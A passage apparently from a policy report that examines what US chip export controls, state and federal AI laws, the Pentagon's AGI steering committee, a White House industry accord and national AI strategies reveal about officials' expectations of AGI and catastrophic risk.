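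By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to figures a House committee released in November (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had told Congress that H200 exports were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Both can be true, because approved sales may never happen and Beijing was blocking many of the imports.

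Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to the Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Exporters need a licence if a data centre will give these companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the diffusion rule. The January policy on the H200 remains in place.

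### The argument from superintelligence

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman explicitly linked chips to superintelligence in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They argued that the right export controls depend largely on whether AI progress will speed up towards superintelligence or stall for a long time. In their view, if superintelligence is achievable, a rival could not copy it quickly, and because China is racing, the United States should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

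That summary comes from a reply published a month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), which accepts the reasoning but argues that progress has stalled. On its account, a blockade made sense if superintelligence was a few years away, needed chips that only America had, and would give whoever built it first a permanent advantage. But making models bigger was now bringing only modest gains, and Chinese companies were building good coding models on Chinese chips, so strict controls would give up the world's biggest chip market for little benefit.

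Later test results undermine the premise of a plateau. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve completely, and the best model scored 0.5%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard version of the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that month that the best models had gained about 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. These results make a stall before February 2026 unlikely, though they don't show that superintelligence is near.

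Brookings argued that loosening the controls was right if superintelligence was distant, which is a claim about good policy. We can infer from the loosening that Trump's officials thought superintelligence was distant only if we assume that they tied chip policy to its timing, as Sullivan does. Some of them, including Sriram Krishnan, did dismiss the idea that AGI was imminent. But David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, which would be a reason to sell chips no matter when AGI arrived.

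Later events in 2026 also count against the assumption. If the H200 policy rested on a belief that AI had stalled, the rapid progress of the following months should have created pressure to change it. But Trump said in November that "selling the other chips is a good thing", meaning those below the most advanced, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

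The argument is shaky for the first controls too. The October 2022 rule came out several weeks before ChatGPT, and Brookings dates talk of superintelligence from ChatGPT's release. For 2022, Brookings relies on Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry. Miller thinks "the real cause" was that the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. He points to scaling laws, the finding that models improve as developers use more data and computing power. But an official could believe in scaling laws and still expect them to bring only better translation software and target recognition.

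### Other explanations

Each decision also has explanations that don't involve superintelligence, and some of its details help to tell them apart.

| Decision | What else would explain it | Detail that helps to separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 | Military uses of ordinary AI; economic rivalry | The limits depend on a chip's performance, whoever buys it |
| Update of October 2023 | Nvidia had designed chips to fit the old limits | Officials rejected a milder threshold |
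| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Smuggling through other countries | It controlled model weights as well as chips |
| Its repeal, May 2025 | Market share; protests from industry and allies | No replacement was ready |
| H20 ban and reversal, 2025 | Trade bargaining; lobbying | The government asked for a share of sales |
| H200 sales, December 2025 and January 2026 | Revenue; market share; lobbying; trade bargaining | Only chips that pass through the United States qualify |
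| Remote access rule, November 2026 | A scandal at Nvidia | It exempts systems that only recommend products or content |

The reasons published with the 2022 rule are mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It explained that the rule covered every buyer, not only the Chinese armed forces, because China's merging of civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which products would end up in weapons. The broad limit is therefore consistent with both the military explanation and a race to superintelligence.

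The diffusion rule's control on model weights is the strongest sign in the series that somebody expected transformative AI. Chips have many uses, but a control on weights makes sense only if some models are themselves valuable enough to keep from rivals. Their value could be for ordinary spying or business, but the control at least shows that officials were thinking about what developers would build with the chips. Smuggling is a good alternative explanation for the worldwide licences, though not for the control on weights. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that by the end of 2024 both parties saw diversion to China as the biggest risk.

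The rule is also weaker evidence of what officials believed than it looks. The outgoing administration published it five days before leaving office, so its successor would have to enforce it and deal with angry allies. The government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. Trump's officials still had some interest in restricting models, since they issued an order on Anthropic's in June 2026.

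### What do the H200 conditions protect?

If officials mainly feared that China would train a superintelligent model, they would want to limit a Chinese developer's total computing power. Limiting each chip's performance doesn't achieve this, because a company can buy more of the weaker chips. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, made this objection when Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip. Khan said that selling unlimited numbers of them would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

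The January rule caps chip exports to China at a share of American sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the cap is meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities don't exceed America's, a reason that fits a race. Such a cap protects a lead in overall supply, but if Nvidia sold two million H200s at home, it could apply to send China a million, far more than a developer would need to train a powerful model. McGuire estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026.

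The military explanation also fits these approvals poorly. The rule forbids military uses, but the Pentagon has identified several of the approved companies as having ties to the Chinese military, including Tencent, which was approved for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, which was approved for 75,000. An administration that was mainly worried about the Chinese military would probably have refused their applications first.

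A Chinese company can apply to have H200s shipped to a data centre in China, but the presumption of denial still applies to chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, even though a developer could train the same model in either place. Chips shipped to China directly from another country don't qualify either. This makes sense if the government wants to collect its 25% tariff, which applies to chips that enter the United States on their way to China. Officials could answer that the chips have to come through the United States for testing. They may also want to stop Chinese companies from competing with American cloud providers abroad, which is also a commercial motive.

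A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a small sum for the federal government. Market share fits the official explanations better than revenue does. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

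### Trade talks, lobbying and lost staff

One clear precedent supports the trade explanation. In May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, once Beijing had agreed to resume some sales. A former official who had worked for both Trump and Biden told The Wire China that the administration would do little on export controls until it had settled most of what the president wanted on trade. Trump also made the H200 decision after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping. But the remote access rule took effect on the day the two were due to meet again, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The administration would probably have delayed the rule if it always put trade first.

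Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump for months to let him sell chips to China. When Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025, two analysts recognised Nvidia's private talking points. Because of this lobbying, the decisions may reflect what Nvidia wanted rather than what Trump believed. But Huang may have convinced Trump that the chips hardly mattered, in which case the decisions do reflect Trump's belief, even though it came from Nvidia.

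Many specialists had left by then. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed his whole directorate, which had played a key part in designing Biden's controls. The export control bureau lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on policy and licences. One former official compared it to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The losses can explain why the rules were inconsistent and slow to appear, and they left fewer people to object. They don't explain why the government chose to sell, since licence approvals almost stopped when the staff left. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, it took pressure from above to speed up approvals.

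Even the long delay in restricting remote access to chips may reflect doubts about legal power rather than a lack of fear of Chinese superintelligence. After the diffusion rule ended, Chinese companies could apparently rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes about eighteen months of inaction on this gap. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone.

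The rule's release, which finally came in November, looks like a response to scandal. Huang stepped down amid allegations of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms and that the US government is investigating. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected the executive of spying for China. The bureau released the rule within days. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule and directed its release. Officials had already been working on it, so the scandal may explain its timing better than its content.

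Data centres may sell Chinese companies unlimited computing power for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, but not if the system also generates anything new. Officials would probably not have spared the software that drives Chinese internet companies' sales if they simply wanted to hurt those companies. The exemption suggests that whoever wrote it was concerned about general-purpose AI. But the threshold equals only about 750 H200s, which would also catch a company that runs an ordinary chatbot, and the bureau had approved 200 times as many for Tencent alone. It is hard to explain both decisions by one view of how much computing power China can safely have.

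### What officials said about their motives

The best evidence of the motive for the controls dates from before anybody knew how they would turn out. On 16 September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies like semiconductors was no longer enough, and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the government imposed the controls without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could have taken over some of the sales that American companies lost. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, described this as "a down payment" to show allies that Washington was serious. By accepting the lost sales, the administration showed that it really wanted a lead. But Sullivan was talking about technology in general, not only AI.

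Work on the controls had begun much earlier. Biden's team started on chipmaking equipment during the transition, and several of its members came from Eric Schmidt's national commission or from a Georgetown think tank that had also called for controls on China. Biden approved the plan by early 2022. Former officials say China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made the plan more urgent. These events can explain the timing without a change in anyone's forecast of AGI.

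Most of the other testimony came after the fact. In 2025 Sullivan told The Wire China that the most advanced AI "will confer strategic, military, and intelligence advantages", and unnamed colleagues said that America's lead in AI had been at stake. They had reason to remember it that way, because AI had become much more important by then and they were defending their policy against the people dismantling it. Some evidence from the time supports their account. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary of the December 2024 rules by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes their aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI.

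Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, gave a very different account after leaving the administration in August 2025. He called the idea that the controls aimed to stop the Chinese military from using AI "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that they were about economic competition, because the military would get the chips it needed anyway. Ball had no part in the 2022 decision, so his account is better evidence of what Trump's officials thought than of what Biden's did.

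Biden's officials did not all agree either. In 2023 the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House overruled it. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She was still enforcing the controls at the time and had pressed allies hard to match them.

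### How far the odds move

The controls are only modest evidence that Biden's officials thought AGI was near, since Ben Buchanan, for example, favoured them on almost any assumption. If 70% of governments that expected AGI soon would have imposed the 2022 controls, and 50% of other governments in the same rivalry with China would have done so, someone who saw a 30% chance that the administration expected AGI soon should raise it to about 38%. The control on model weights is stronger evidence, but weaker than it would be if the officials who wrote it had expected to stay in office.

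Trump's approval of H200 sales to China is also weak evidence, but it lowers the odds that he expected AGI soon. A president who expected AGI soon might still sell the chips if he thought they were too old to matter, or that China would otherwise make its own. If 30% of presidents who expected AGI soon would have approved the sales, and 50% of the rest, a 30% estimate that Trump expected AGI soon should fall to about 20%. His H20 reversal adds little evidence because he made it under pressure from the same company.

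We can learn more from the record about whether officials thought AI would be decisive for national power. Biden's team accepted lost sales, unhappy allies and likely retaliation to keep advanced chips from China. Governments rarely do this for a technology they consider merely useful. If 60% of governments that thought AI decisive would have gone that far, and 15% of the others, then an initial estimate of 30% that Biden's team thought AI decisive should rise to about 63%. Trump's officials also speak of dominance in AI, but they let China buy AI chips in return for a 25% share of the sales. They seem to have meant dominance through selling to everybody.

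The two administrations may have differed most over what government can achieve. Sacks criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. An official who agreed with Sacks could expect superintelligence in three years and still approve sales of the H200, believing that refusing would only help Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

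The controls reveal almost nothing about whether American officials thought AI could cause a catastrophe. The dangers the 2022 rule cites are Chinese missiles and surveillance. An official could have supported every restriction whether they thought AI itself was perfectly safe or thought it might kill everyone and wanted America to have more time.

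## What do laws and voluntary agreements show?

A president and a few departments can restrict chip exports, but a law needs the votes of many legislators, and nobody knows what most of them expect from AI. A law is evidence of what enough of them could accept. Suppose a bill to make companies test powerful models passes with 55 of 100 votes. Thirty legislators support it because they fear a catastrophe, 15 because their voters dislike technology companies, and 10 because a large local company already runs the tests and wants its rivals to pay for them too. If 10 of the 30 who feared a catastrophe had voted against the bill because they thought it too weak, it would have failed, and the legislature would have looked less worried than it was.

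Members of Congress also vote on many measures at once. They attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy, because they pass it every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. A senator could vote for that act to raise soldiers' pay without having read any of the AI provisions.

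The details of a law are therefore more informative than the fact that it passed. The most useful details are the harms it names, the threshold that triggers it, its start date, the penalty and who enforces it.

| Law | Harms named | Threshold | Start | Largest fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", including loss of control | Training took over 10²⁵ operations | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
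| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Never | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | State attorney general |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
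| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |

### Harms and thresholds

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates ordinary uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Its rules on systemic risk apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and the binding text defines that risk broadly, as large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Loss of control appears in an explanatory recital, which mentions problems with aligning AI with human intent. The July 2025 code of practice also lists it, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but they don't have to sign it.

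California's SB 53 includes loss of control in its definition of a catastrophic incident. To qualify, an incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The drafters took the last possibility seriously enough to write it into the law. But the law's threshold of 50 deaths is lower than the toll of many plane crashes, so a legislator who expected accidents on that scale and nothing worse could have supported it.

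The thresholds are based on the number of basic calculations that a developer uses to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably exceeded the European threshold, and the American one is ten times higher. Lawmakers wanted a number that they could check before anyone had tested a model, so the difference doesn't show that Europeans were ten times more worried. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold.

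The revenue threshold in the American laws is harder to reconcile with fear of catastrophe. A company with $400 million in revenue could build a model as dangerous as Google's and still escape most of the duties. The exemption protects smaller companies, and legislators who were worried about catastrophe may have accepted it to win votes.

### Fines and dates

The largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds. Its largest possible fine under the European rules would be about $12 billion. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the Californian fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue and the European one more than 3%.

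California's fine is also small compared with the harm the law describes. If a company's carelessness created a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected damage would be $10 million, ten times the fine. But the fine is for failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident, and SB 53 doesn't stop the victims of a disaster from suing under ordinary law. The fine may be enough to make companies disclose what they know, if they also care about their reputations.

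The EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide revenue for banned uses of AI such as social scoring, but only up to 3% for breaking the rules on systemic risk. Lawmakers probably set the higher limit for conduct that companies can easily recognise and avoid, and the lower one for duties that nobody yet knew how to fulfil. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that they thought scoring citizens was worse than neglecting the risk of losing control of AI.

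We can infer less about governments' beliefs from start dates, because legislators give companies time to adapt to most new laws. Companies covered by the European rules had a year before the Commission could fine them, and New York allowed about as long before its law took effect.

### From veto to signature

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In the decision model, these choices are consistent with an unchanged view of the danger, because the bills were different. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a way to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The largest developers already published such plans, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

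New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating the fines down to a tenth of those amounts. The legislators who accepted the smaller fines were presumably still as worried about AI as they had been in June.

After SB 1047 failed, audit requirements returned in other state laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and in October 2026 California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm attributes the wave of state laws partly to more powerful models and recent cyberattacks by AI agents. Voters had also noticed the attacks, so the laws may reflect legislators' fear of AI or their fear of voters.

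### A federal law about human extinction

In December 2022, Congress passed a little-noticed law on existential risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, as part of the annual defence bill. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced it earlier that year, before ChatGPT was released. The act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks over the next 30 years, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies.

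RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, published the assessment in October 2024 and included AI among the six hazards. It found that AI could make other catastrophes more likely and that the evidence for estimating the danger was poor.

The law is good evidence that Portman, Peters and their staff thought human extinction was a proper subject for government planning. It is weak evidence of what Congress thought, because an assessment costs little and members were voting on the whole defence budget. The law's list of risks also includes an asteroid strike, so a risk's presence on the list does not show that Congress expects it to happen soon.

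### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The 2026 defence act, signed in December 2025, brought AGI into federal law. Section 1535 ordered the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must develop a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and consider how humans could override advanced AI. The full text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

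Senator Mike Rounds's original bill, as the U.S. Senate (2025) printed it in July, would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the duties without defining it, as Lawfare noted. Members could therefore vote for the same provision while meaning different things by AGI, from an automated staff officer to a machine smarter than a Nobel laureate. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the outside group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the committee as one of the five.

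Beyond that long list of subjects, Congress requires the committee only to meet every three months, send it a report by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of that year. Basumallik and her colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They warn that such committees sometimes serve to send Congress a signal rather than to start serious work.

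It isn't clear whether the committee has met. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law doesn't require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on the committee within 60 days, and his questions were mostly about China. He wanted it to identify China's most influential AI figures and investigate what sabotage of advanced models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

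If the steering committee has not met, ordinary neglect is enough to explain it, so the silence doesn't prove that the generals don't believe in AGI. The Pentagon also neglects AI committees that it already uses. Its Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials were busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports government auditors' finding that the office responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

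The same defence act gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to assess the major AI systems it uses. If Congress had expected AGI in 2027, it would probably have set an earlier deadline, but it might well have chosen the same date without ever considering when AGI might arrive.

### Bills about superintelligence

Bills that treat superintelligence as a danger have not advanced so far. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that defined artificial superintelligence and would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. In March 2026 a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) proposed stopping data centre construction until Congress passed safety laws, and cited calls by AI pioneers to prohibit superintelligence.

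Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced that September, goes furthest. The version they announced on 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so, according to their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That would have banned AGI as most people define it. By 23 September, matching human abilities was no longer enough for a system to be covered, according to the sponsors' summary reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

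Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence threatens companies with a "corporate death penalty", and the sponsors compare its prison sentences to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. These penalties are far heavier than a $1 million fine, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican Congress. Sponsors who don't expect their bill to pass can propose harsh penalties without having to bargain for votes or deal with the effects. The penalties are therefore better evidence of what Sanders and Casar want voters to think of superintelligence than of what they would enact if they had the votes.

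### What the companies promised the White House

In the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also agreed to check that the models don't hack into systems. They promised an internal team to confirm that these controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both.

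The White House's AI accord with industry leaders says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, and it leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

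The promises required little of the companies, because many of them already had safety teams. Biden had also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, when his officials were openly worried about catastrophe. We would therefore expect voluntary agreements both from an administration that doesn't fear AI and from one that does but has no law to enforce.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should respond. The announcement gave it no powers, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gives it a role in enforcing the accord.

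At its first meeting, the Force agreed to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and on ways for companies to warn the government about breaches. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But its reported charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

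### Disbelief or dislike of regulation?

Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). If he meant it, the accord was a way to calm voters before the midterm elections. But his officials give reasons for avoiding regulation that don't depend on AI being safe. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help America address the risks. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, the personnel director, argued in a CNBC interview that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries. Officials who thought AI extremely dangerous could make both arguments if they also thought that only the leading country could control it.

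The administration doesn't deny that data centres may raise electricity prices, but its response to that problem was a voluntary pledge too. In March 2026 seven technology companies pledged to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need. Since the administration prefers pledges even for a problem it accepts, its choice of a pledge for AI safety is weak evidence of whether it believes in the danger.

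The administration's reliance on existing law is more revealing. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump promising that the government would be "looking for BAD" and could deal with it through the criminal and civil courts. Kupor also pointed to product-liability law. Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, though the threat of a lawsuit can make companies more careful. But no court could compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed most people or put AI beyond human control. Officials who are content with the courts probably expect serious but limited harms, like those of a dangerous drug or a faulty aircraft.

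The lack of monitoring is also evidence that the administration did not fear catastrophe. An administration that hated regulation but feared catastrophe would still want to know whether the companies were keeping their promises, and it could arrange inspections in a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that by 8 November the administration had not said how it would check. Suppose 30% of administrations that feared catastrophe would have left this open for so long, compared with 70% of other administrations. An analyst who started with a 30% probability that the administration feared catastrophe should then lower it to about 16%. However, Kupor said that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, and the Force was considering how to verify their claims independently. The June 2026 orders on frontier models also set up a voluntary process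 for checking models before release. If the Force's report proposes inspections with real consequences, the analyst should reverse much of this reduction.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants Congress to slow AI development, expects that passing a strong law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto by Trump takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour.

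The veto also affects how much votes reveal about what members of Congress believe. A Democrat who knows that Trump will block a strict AI law can vote for it without having to live with the consequences, so the vote is weaker evidence of belief. A Republican who votes to override a president of their own party risks much more. Eleven Republican senators doing so would be much better evidence of alarm in Congress than 56 Democrats voting for a bill that they expect to fail.

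Budget and defence bills are more promising as evidence, because the president can't easily veto them and the parties have to trade one priority for another. Wiblin thinks the obvious thing to bargain for is a large budget increase for the government's AI testing office. If Democrats gave up something their voters wanted in exchange, that would show how much they value testing. Members of Congress may also use a defence bill to override state AI laws such as SB 53. They dropped an earlier attempt shortly before the 2026 defence act passed. A vote to override could mean members think the states exaggerate the danger, or only that they dislike having fifty sets of rules.

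The new Congress can also make company staff testify under oath without a new law or the president's signature. It will be in office when the Pentagon's report on AGI is due on 31 January 2027. The law requires the steering committee to analyse AI's forecast path towards AGI over several time horizons, and to publish everything that isn't classified. If the committee does this properly, the report will be closer to an official American forecast of AGI than anything in the statutes.

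## What do national strategies and official economic forecasts plan for?

The Pentagon's AGI report is not due until the end of January 2027, but governments have already published many plans for AI, and some official economists have estimated how much AI will add to growth. These plans and forecasts are easier to check than speeches, because a plan can assign work to particular people and a forecast can turn out wrong.

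### How officials write a strategy

In Washington, a strategy often begins with a deadline from the president. In January 2025 Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, and they received more than 10,000 public comments. White House staff usually write a draft, sometimes from paragraphs that departments send in about their own work, and then circulate it for clearance. Each department looks for sentences that would give it unfunded work or hand its work to somebody else. The staff settle objections by changing the wording, so an instruction to test every powerful model by June might become a promise to explore options for testing. Officials can accept that wording whether they expect AGI in three years or consider it a fantasy.

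Departments readily approve sweeping statements about AI's importance because these commit them to nothing. A specific task is better evidence of what officials expect, especially if it has an owner, a deadline and funding. A department that accepts such a task can visibly fail, so it will normally object unless it wants the task or has almost finished it.

| Document | Owner | Deadline | Money |
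|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Named agencies | Usually, counted in days | None of its own |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Lead agencies for most actions | Almost none | None of its own |
| US National Security Strategy, 2025 | None for AI | None for AI | None for AI |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Government departments | Dates for many actions | About £2 billion, added five months later |
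| EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Mainly the European Commission | Dates for many actions | €20 billion for its largest project, if investors join |

### The American plans

Biden's memorandum is strongest at assigning responsibility and setting deadlines. It gave the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum does not contain the term AGI, but the last two items show that somebody involved was thinking about loss of control. Most of the rest is about preparing for competition with other countries, for example by protecting AI companies from foreign spies.

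The institute met the deadline easily. With its British counterpart, it published tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December. But it had signed testing agreements with both companies in August, two months before Biden signed the memorandum, so some of the work it was instructed to do was already under way. Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum on his first day back in office and had his officials review the policies made under the order. The testing continued anyway, which is better evidence than the memorandum that both administrations valued it.

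Trump's AI Action Plan contains more than 90 actions and names a lead agency for most of them. It compares AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at once, but does not mention AGI. It acknowledges that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work, and in response proposes a DARPA-led research programme on interpreting and controlling AI, with no budget or start date. The plan also asks the Labor Department to set up a research hub to prepare scenarios for a range of effects on jobs. This is roughly what one would expect from officials who took large-scale automation seriously but didn't know whether it would happen.

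On the day the White House published the plan, Trump carried out the parts that needed only his signature. He signed orders to speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI and keep ideological bias out of the models that the government buys. Progress on screening purchases of synthetic DNA has been slower. In May 2025 Trump had given his science office 90 days to revise the government's screening rules, and the office missed the deadline. It did so even though it was clearly responsible for the task and most officials agree that engineered pathogens are dangerous, so the delay is poor evidence of what anyone believed about AI.

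The National Security Strategy, which Congress requires from the president, came out in December 2025. Its drafters wanted American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. They gave AI no section of its own and did not discuss AGI or loss of control. They could easily have added a paragraph on AGI, so the omission suggests that they did not consider AGI one of the president's main security concerns. They may instead have thought the subject too sensitive for a public document, since Biden's memorandum had a classified annex.

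### Britain's plan and its risk register

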